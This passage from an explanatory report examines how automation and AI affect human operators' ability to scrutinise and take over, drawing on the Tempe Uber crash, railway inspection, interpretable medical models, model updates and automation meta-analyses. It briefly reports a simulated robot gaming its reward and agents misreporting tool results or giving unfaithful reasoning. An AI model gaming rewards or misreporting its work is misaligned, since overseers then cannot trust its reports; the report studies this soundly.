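Scores cause a related problem by reducing many different cases to one number. The OECD calls such data "derived" and gives credit and fraud scores as examples. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed benefit claims, for example, saw the score without the reasons for it.

Even a well-chosen category can go out of date while the system is running. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, describes this problem in weapons that select targets by comparing sensor data with profiles fixed in advance. A house may be a lawful target while enemy forces are using it and stop being one when they leave, but a sensor detects the same walls before and after. Unless the profile includes current use, the weapon will still register a match, and the person who activated it does not know which house it will strike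 or when.

### What the Tempe car registered, and what its operator was told

Sensing, fusion and categories all played a part in the Tempe crash. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The software classified surrounding objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown). The category strongly influenced the path the software predicted for an object. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

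The software assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that one was crossing the road by extrapolating from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Each time it changed an object's category, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman as a new object after each change, even though she was walking steadily across the road with a bicycle.

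| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
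| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sound |

At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software was to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

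An alert at that moment would probably have come too late to stop the car. Braking tests at the site implied that a driver had to be braking fully at least about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An operator who relied on the software to warn her could at best have swerved or reduced the force of the collision. To stop in time, she would have had to see the danger herself through the windscreen.

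Uber's operator had a clear view of the lit street, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The crash is therefore weak evidence that automated sensing takes independent evidence away from operators, because she could have seen the woman by watching the road.

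The case is better evidence of how little an operator may learn about a system's errors. A tablet in the car displayed the route and the car's movement, and operators could use it to tag unusual behaviour by the software. But the car drove normally for several seconds while the software's classification of the woman kept changing, so even a watchful operator would have had nothing to tag. An operator might well have seen the woman and braked, but would have had no reason to suspect that the software had failed to identify what was in front of the car.

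The data model's categories left out people crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber's operators knew to expect them. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and several told investigators that they met them routinely. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict such crossings and to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed. In the company's simulation, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the data model.

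### When sensors widen the operator's view

Sensors can also show people things they would otherwise miss. The radar in the Tempe car first detected the woman while the car was still coming out of a curve. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The radar may therefore have detected her 1.7 seconds before an attentive driver would have, but the operator received no warning during that time.

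Some evidence supports wider sensing on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded from several years of tests that automated measurement had potential safety benefits. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the railways make the stronger claim that tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern showed safety improving even with visual inspections cut to two a month.

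The test results as a whole call for caution because, according to the regulator's letter, several participating railways never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum. Their results can show that adding a sensor to human inspection helps, but not that a sensor can replace some of it. Better evidence may come from the waiver, which the regulator plans to review after its first year. The railway CSX intended to start using the waiver in July 2026 (Leffler, *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, 2026).

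Norfolk Southern's test suggests that automated sensing could also help by giving inspectors more time to check what sensors cannot. According to *automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*, on the trade site Railway Supply, the company reported improvements in areas that its automated system could not detect, though so far this is only the company's own account. The railways expect the waiver to free inspectors from routine patrols so that they can concentrate on switches and other equipment that needs a manual check, which may explain the improvements.

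A new sensor can let an operator check more or less, depending largely on whether the organisation keeps the raw data in a form the operator can read. The US waiver applies this principle by treating any reading beyond the limits as a defect unless a qualified person who has examined the data finds the reading to be an error. Even a readable recording can show less than a person at the scene could see. In the video from the Tempe car, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably better than the video implied. Someone who judged the operator from the recording alone might have concluded that the operator had no chance to prevent the collision.

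A second source of evidence helps more, provided it does not miss the same things as the first. Railways using the waiver must send someone to measure each reported defect on the ground. This catches false alarms but not missed defects, so the remaining weekly inspection is still needed. The regulator may also run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results. Uber, by contrast, had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had begun to reduce the crew from two operators to one. Volvo's simulations suggest that the built-in system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

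Operators also need to know how uncertain the system's information is. Railways have to record whether the measuring equipment was working during each run and list any stretch it missed, so that nobody mistakes missing data for track in good condition. Fault reports of this kind would not have been enough in Tempe, where Uber's software reported no sensor failures. The problem there was that the software changed its classification of a detected object several times in a few seconds.

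Displaying that instability would have had drawbacks. An alert for every doubtful object could have produced the false alarms that Uber feared, and a display on the tablet would have drawn the operator's eyes away from the road. The ICRC lists enough time to intervene among the things a supervisor needs, and a lack of time limits how much a display of uncertainty can help. An inspector with a doubtful photograph can ask for another picture or send a crew to the rail, but a driver at 44 miles an hour has only a few seconds and is better off using them to watch the road.

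## Learning approach: from written rules to trained models

An inspector with a clear photograph of the track may still not know why the classifier flagged it. Whether the inspector can find out depends partly on the system's learning approach, meaning whether people wrote the rule that turns inputs into outputs or a program derived it from data. Under the OECD framework, assessors also consider whether a model contains knowledge that experts wrote down, patterns learned from data, or both; whether it keeps changing after release; and how easily people can follow the link between its inputs and outputs.

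Each approach gives the operator something different to compare an output with.

| Approach | What people specify | What the machine works out | What an operator can compare an output with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The rules | The result for each case | The rules |
| Supervised learning | Examples labelled with the right answers | A rule linking inputs to answers | The answer a competent person would give |
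| Unsupervised learning | Examples without answers | Groups or patterns | No agreed answer, only whether the pattern is useful |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, and somewhere to practise | A strategy | The eventual result, or a strategy people already know |
| Learning after release | A first model and a way of updating it | A rule that keeps changing | Past outputs, which may have come from a different rule |
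| General-purpose language model | A large body of text, further training and a request | A response in almost any form | Source documents, tests or the operator's own knowledge |
| AI agent | A goal, tools and limits | A sequence of steps | The end result, and any steps the operator has time to read |

One system can combine several learning approaches. In the OECD's example, self-driving cars use both written rules about turns and speed limits and vision software trained on labelled pictures.

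### Rules and labelled examples

Written rules are the easiest to check, because an operator who has the rule and the input can work out what the output should have been. The ICRC describes air defence systems that fire when an incoming object is within a set speed range and on a certain trajectory. A supervisor with the same radar data could in principle check whether the object met those criteria.

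A system built from many simple rules can still confuse its operator. *A Human Factors Engineering Education Perspective on Data Science* (Hannon, Rantanen et al., 2019) describes how pilots in the 1980s and 1990s got into trouble when they could not understand what their autopilots were doing, though those autopilots followed fixed rules. An operator can also know a rule without knowing what will follow from it. A landmine explodes when something above a certain weight presses on it, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC therefore distinguishes the predictability of a system's process from the predictability of its consequences.

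In supervised learning, developers supply inputs together with the right answers, and a program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers come close to the right ones. Hannon and colleagues mention neural networks with as many as 150 million weights, and far larger networks exist today. Nobody writes a rule such as "a dark line across the rail is a crack", so the inspector in railway design B has no rule to consult. But the question has a right answer that someone can find by looking at the rail, which is almost as good as having a rule.

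People decide what counts as a right answer, as with the railway's "crack" and "no crack" labels. Hannon and colleagues give the example of a shopping site that learns from past purchases. Its developers have to decide whether an item the customer later returned counts as a purchase.

Trained image models also make mistakes that people would not. According to the ICRC, a program trained only on pictures of cats on chairs may fail to recognise a cat anywhere else, or may label a picture of an empty chair as a cat. An inspector who checks mainly for the errors people tend to make could overlook these.

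### Patterns and rewards

In unsupervised learning, the railway might give a program its 10,000 photographs without labels, and the program would group them by similarity and list perhaps 40 that fit no group. Some of the 40 may show cracks, and others a dropped glove or a new type of fastening. An inspector can judge whether each picture deserves a closer look, but has no correct grouping to check the program's against. A second program that measured similarity differently could produce a different list without either list being wrong.

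In reinforcement learning, developers set a reward and the program finds a strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulation. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground.

Anyone watching that robot could see that something had gone wrong, but an unfamiliar strategy that might be good is harder to judge. If a program that had learned to minimise delays and derailments slowed trains on a sound stretch of track, a supervisor could not easily tell whether it had made a mistake or was reducing the load on a weaker stretch further on. Comparing its decision with what an experienced controller would have done would show that the two differed, but not which was right. The results might show that,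 but derailments are so rare that it could take years.

### Changing models, language models and agents

Most developers of civilian systems finish training before release because, according to the ICRC, learning during use leads to more errors. The ICRC gives the example of a chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon began expressing extremist views.

The OECD distinguishes models that learn from data they can't influence, such as share prices, from those that learn from the effects of their own actions. The model in railway design C is the second kind. Its speed limits change how the track wears, and it then learns from the worn track. A supervisor who found in March that it set limits too high on curves could not assume that it still did in June. Even a fixed model can become less accurate as conditions change, which the OECD calls drift.

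General-purpose language models raise a different problem. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to check it against, and the model may present invented material as fact. An operator has to break the output into parts and find a test for each. Suppose an inspector asks for a summary of a year's track reports. The inspector can compare every date and defect count in the summary with the reports, but to find out whether the summary omits something important, the inspector has to read all the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. (Many models also produce reasoning text, though it does not always reflect what led to the answer.)

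An AI agent adds intermediate steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents in which separate model-driven parts plan, act and evaluate, so information can get lost between them before anyone sees an output. An agent may also call a real tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the error. If an agent takes 50 steps and one is wrong, an operator who reads five at random has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the wrong one.

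### Opacity and automation are separate

A system is opaque to the extent that people cannot work out why it produced a given output. Opacity is separate from automation, and every combination of the two exists. They are easy to confuse because the systems in the later rows of the table are mostly more opaque than those in the first row, and include the most highly automated ones.

| | Low degree of automation | High degree of automation |
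|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | A calculator that adds up a published risk score for a doctor | A thermostat |
| **Opaque** | A neural network that points out possible skin cancers to a doctor | An AI agent that manages an inbox unattended |

A thermostat performs all four stages of its task, and anyone can explain why it turned the heating on. Perhaps nobody can explain why the skin-cancer network, which performs only part of the analysis, picked out a particular mole, but the doctor can still scrutinise that output by examining the patient and reading the medical history. Operators may therefore still be able to scrutinise an opaque system's output if they have other evidence and time to use it.

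Weapons are the clearest example of high automation with simple software. The ICRC cites SIPRI's count of 49 existing weapon systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and notes that such weapons generally run on simple written rules.

In practice, more automated systems still tend to be more opaque. A thermostat needs only one rule because it responds to one variable. A machine working alone has to adapt more when its surroundings are more varied. The ICRC contrasts a program that specifies both a robot's destination and its route with one that specifies only the destination and leaves the route to the machine. Written rules require somebody to foresee each situation, so an organisation that wants to automate decisions in a messy environment usually uses a trained model. Automating more stages also means connecting more models. The OECD observes that combining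 models often improves accuracy but lets errors spread, especially if a later model does not account for the uncertainty in an earlier model's output.

In 2019 the ICRC found that most civilian uses of machine learning either avoided safety-critical tasks or kept a person to authorise specific actions. Organisations were cautious and tended to use opaque systems for advice while letting simple ones act. AI agents depart from that pattern because they let an opaque model act.

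Opacity complicates the argument that automation reduces scrutiny. If operators catch fewer errors in an opaque, highly automated system than in a simple manual one, either the opacity or the automation could be the reason. Experiments have to vary the two separately to find out.

### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

Opacity can matter a great deal even when a system only advises. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability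 that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing would score 0.5.)

Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have removed the care that had kept such patients alive.

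The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The project instead chose logistic regression, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which described 14,199 patients by 46 features such as age, temperature and blood tests. They used a model that adds up separate contributions:

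risk score = baseline + one term for each feature + terms for a few pairs of features

A doctor can look at each single-feature term as a graph. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so a score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point alone raises the risk from that baseline to about 23%.

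This readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a less readable method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It contained the asthma pattern again, and it also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and noted that an expert could delete or redraw any of these graphs without rebuilding the model.

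Accuracy tests alone would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same special care, and a model scored better for predicting that they would survive. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

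Researchers found the asthma rule while studying a whole model before anyone used it, whereas a doctor on duty sees one patient at a time. A readable model could show the doctor that asthma had reduced a patient's score, and the doctor could then object, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether busy doctors would notice.

### Whether readable models can replace opaque ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for such models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. With structured data (tables of variables that each have a clear meaning), she finds that the gap between complex and simple methods is often small once analysts have prepared the data well. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so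 at least one of them is likely to be simple. One of her examples is a short list of if-then rules, using only age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. She concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well.

Caruana and colleagues' second medical dataset supports her on accuracy. They trained models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model had an AUC of 0.7833 and the best unreadable one 0.7835. But the readable model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study closely, so the researchers showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That may be enough to question a single prediction, but a reader could easily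 miss another asthma rule among the thousands of other terms.

The 1990s results also show that the size of the accuracy gap depends on the methods available. A hospital that insisted on logistic regression at the time lost a lot of accuracy on one dataset, and more accurate methods that people could still read came only later.

Critics usually reply that Rudin's argument does not carry over to images, language or agents. A blood pressure reading means something by itself, so a graph of risk against blood pressure does too. But a program receives an image as a huge array of numbers, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of cancer risk against the brightness of one pixel. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and an agent's output is a course of action. Rudin does not fully accept the objection for images. Her research group has built image classifiers that compare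 parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, which people can inspect. That approach suits tasks with a fixed set of categories, but the equivalent for a program that writes reports or runs an inbox is much less clear.

Both sides can be right about different systems. Rudin's argument is strongest for risk scores in welfare, credit and criminal justice. The Dutch benefits model, for instance, combined a few dozen risk factors, and its reviewers might have had a readable score if the tax authorities had wanted one. An opaque classifier is easier to defend for track photographs because the inspector can look at the picture. The railway could also limit the opaque part to finding cracks and use a written rule to set the speed limit. Agents are the hardest case because their models are not readable and nobody looks at the evidence for most of their steps.

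### How updates undo an operator's experience

People who cannot read a model can still learn from experience where it goes wrong. An inspector may discover that the classifier often mistakes wet leaves for cracks and check the cracks it reports near leaves with extra care. An update to the model can make this knowledge useless or harmful.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead get a reliable answer, but they earned nothing for that object. Always accepting the advice would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning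 when Marvin was wrong. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. Marvin might now be wrong only about *small* blue squares, for example. These players did better than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly. Those players did worse than they would have with the less accurate version, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

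The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not judge an object by looking at it and depended entirely on knowing Marvin's habits. A track inspector who can examine the photograph has more protection against the system's errors. Someone who reviews only a risk score is closer to the players' position.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining causes the problem. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

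compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

They trained one model on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. When they used logistic regression to predict deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40, meaning that the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. They proposed penalising new errors during training, and found that this could often improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by far more for a few people.

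Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that in some updates more than 60% of results got worse in this way, and that such losses were more common when the overall improvement was small. The figures for summaries need care because a slight drop in a quality score can count as a loss. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. No warning sign they tested was the best at identifying the affected answers across all tasks and updates. Many of the signs also require access to a model's internal workings, which companies that offer models only over the internet do not provide.

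Operators may not know an update has happened. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their models this way. All nine label versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general product name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one in its safety evaluation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. Formatting alone can stop code from running, so the drop does not prove that the model had become worse at programming, but software that relied on the old format would still have failed. The paper recommends that organisations run their own tests on each update and block any that fail.

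People are poor at recognising a bad update unless they see the right examples. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a program that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After a warning that updates could make the program worse, most of them watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. When the new version was worse overall, participants who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose the better one 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who watched a grid on which the two versions' scores differed most. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking users whether a demonstration helped would not have revealed the difference.

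The participants were not experts and the task was a simple game, but the method would be easy to adapt. The railway could run its old and new classifiers over the same photographs and send inspectors the ones that the two classified differently. It could do so only if it had kept the old classifier and the supplier had told it about the new one.

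## Situation awareness and skill: whether automation leaves operators less able to step in

An inspector who compares the answers of two track classifiers still has to know what a cracked rail looks like. People learn this by inspecting track, which they do less as machines do more of it. Long before the current wave of AI, researchers were studying whether this loss of practice leaves plant operators and pilots less able to step in.

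### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process industries such as power and chemical plants. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. That leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the new jobs of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, whereas novices make the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice. An operator who is out of practice also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that the last adjustment was clumsy. Takeovers call for more skill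 than normal running because they usually happen when something is already wrong.

Taking over from automation also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall this well only if they use it often, and acquire it properly only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, and that later generations would not have their skills. The second is an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

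Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

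One of Bainbridge's ironies applies even to a fully alert and practised operator. She considers it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people. The person cannot follow the computer's calculations as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Practice and attention are therefore not enough for scrutiny without independent evidence about the case, such as the inspector's photograph.

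Bainbridge's paper argues from experience and earlier studies, and does not measure how fast operators' ability falls as automation rises. Some of its examples also complicate the claim that automation leaves operators less able to step in. In a 1980 study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

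### Endsley's automation conundrum

Later researchers called the operator's running picture "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), by the engineer Mica Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that "more automation" can mean more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels or longer sequences of steps.

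Endsley traces the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of attention and a loss of engagement. People become less engaged when they watch a machine choose an action, because they can overlook information they would have to take in to choose for themselves. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers of AI decision aids often mean to support a person's analysis but unintentionally replace it, and the person risks becoming a passive supervisor.

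The conundrum concerns the operator, so it can hold even where automation makes the whole system safer. Suppose a track classifier makes 100 errors in 10,000 pictures and an alert inspector catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better classifier makes only 10 errors, but the inspector has grown used to it being right and catches only 4, so 6 get through. The railway is safer even though the inspector's catch rate has halved, but it would be badly mistaken to count on the inspector to catch 80% of the new classifier's errors.

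Operators may not notice their own decline. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies which found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness matched objective measures very poorly. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, since a driver who has less steering to do can look around more or stop paying attention. Endsley's explanation is that drivers' awareness becomes more variable and they cannot tell when it is low.

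Some of the evidence for the conundrum comes from accidents. One review that Endsley cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had struggled to understand or work with the automation. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots stepped in successfully, so it cannot show whether more automation makes failure to step in more likely. To test that, researchers have to give people different amounts of automation and compare how often they fail to step in.

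### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The main attempt to combine such experiments is the 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and her colleagues. It tests what they call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. Several of them defend the meta-analysis in a later reply by Wickens and colleagues.

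The 18 experiments covered tasks such as process control and flying, and measured results in different units. To combine them, the researchers converted everything to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with fully manual work at 0. They then ranked the same conditions by result, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant and a tie otherwise. Finally, they calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ), and averaged it over the experiments. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

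τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares manual inspection against railway designs B and C, and then switches the machines off. The people who had worked by hand do best, followed by those who had used design C and then those who had used design B. The more automated condition does worse in two of the three pairs and better in one, so τ = (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. If performance fell at every step up in automation, τ would be −1.

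| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The average for performance after a failure is almost the same as in the invented example. Ignoring ties, it corresponds to the more automated condition doing worse in about two pairs out of three. For routine performance, the more automated condition did better in about three pairs out of four, so the benefit is more consistent than the harm. Neither figure measures the size of the differences, because reacting one second later and losing control of the plant could both count simply as a lower rank.

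The experiments also produced mixed results. Performance after a failure was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and most of the others showed little or no relation. Situation awareness improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments that measured it.

The *p*-values should also be read with care. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. These tests were one-tailed, so they counted only effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, would double the values to about .06 for performance after a failure and .10 for situation awareness. However, the researchers acknowledge that counting every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden real effects in small experiments.

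Their most striking result suggests that the costs begin when automation goes beyond gathering or analysing information and helps to select an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average τ was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action yourself keeps you aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. On the railway, this would put the danger point between design B, in which the inspector decides what to do about each flagged picture, and design C, in which the model sets the speed limits.

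That −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The idea is plausible, but other laboratories need to confirm it.

The analysis's definition of failure also limits how far its results apply to scrutiny. In the experiments behind the −.337, the automation broke down completely and participants had to do the task by hand, but they did not have to notice that it had stopped. An AI system that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running and looks the same as before. The analysis counted cases in which people missed an event that the automation had missed, or followed its bad advice, as signs of poor situation awareness, together with direct tests of what people knew. The figure most relevant to catching a wrong output is therefore the −.294, which mixes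 several kinds of measurement.

### The nuclear simulator and the reply

Jamieson and Skraaning criticised the meta-analysis and singled out the four experiments that did not use students. One tested air traffic controllers and another tested airline pilots, both at their own jobs. The other two tested military personnel, either on a futuristic task or on one outside their expertise. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a failure, the outcome that matters most to a control room, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation.

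In the same critique, Jamieson and Skraaning reported first results from their own experiment, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack model. In the experiment, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. The crews worked either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Workload did not fall, and performance during failures did not get worse.

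Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The failure in the experiment was a valve in the plant that did not close. The computerised procedures kept working and may have helped the crews deal with it, so the experiment did not test how crews cope when the automation itself fails.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators which plant parameters were important. A trained operator might know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A more common method is to pause the simulation and ask about current values. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.

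Finally, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and thought this evidence deserved more weight. It deserves some weight, because experienced crews know their work. But if people judge their own awareness as badly as Endsley reports, we cannot tell from their ratings whether their awareness fell.

The objection about the valve seems to rule out reading the experiment as a refutation. The procedure system never gave the crews a wrong output, so the results cannot show whether they would have recognised one. The experiment is still evidence against the broader claim that highly automated support leaves professionals less able to cope with trouble in general, and it tests that claim in conditions closer to real work than almost any study in the meta-analysis.

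### What counts as a failure of automation

Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test their predictions properly. It uses three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. Experiments typically make an automatic function disappear without explanation, but in many accidents the automation keeps working as designed. A faulty sensor may feed it bad data, or two automatic systems may work against each other. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, for example, responded to a false sensor reading as it was designed to.

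Their article drew 15 commentaries. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasises the display, and argues that the main job is to make sure pilots understand what the automatic systems are doing, whether or not those systems have failed. If this is right, operators of two equally automated systems could differ greatly in how well they understand them, because one system has a clearer display. The 2014 analysis found no effect of display design, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

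Other commentators pointed out that experiments usually present failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. Operators in real workplaces often can, and may therefore cope better than the experiments suggest. But many experiments include several failures in one session. People often miss the first and do better on later ones, while an operator of a very reliable system may meet only one failure in years. Results that average over several failures may therefore make operators look more alert than they would be at work. Nobody knows which of these two opposite biases is larger.

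In a decade-long dispute, Onnasch and her co-authors have shown that in simulator studies, mostly with students, more automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance when operators return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that there is very little evidence of this pattern among professionals in complex plants, but they have not ruled it out. A decisive experiment would give professionals a highly reliable system, let them get used to it, and then have the system produce one wrong output that the professionals had the means to recognise.

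### Drivers who supervise their cars

Driving offers far more evidence from people outside the laboratory. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It compared manual driving with SAE level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise constantly.

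Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered medium, and did not differ significantly between roads and simulators. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated it.

The results for other activities, such as using a phone, were less clear. Drivers did these more often with the automation on. The difference was large in the simulators, but that result came from only three groups of participants, and on real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant. These results also showed signs of publication bias.

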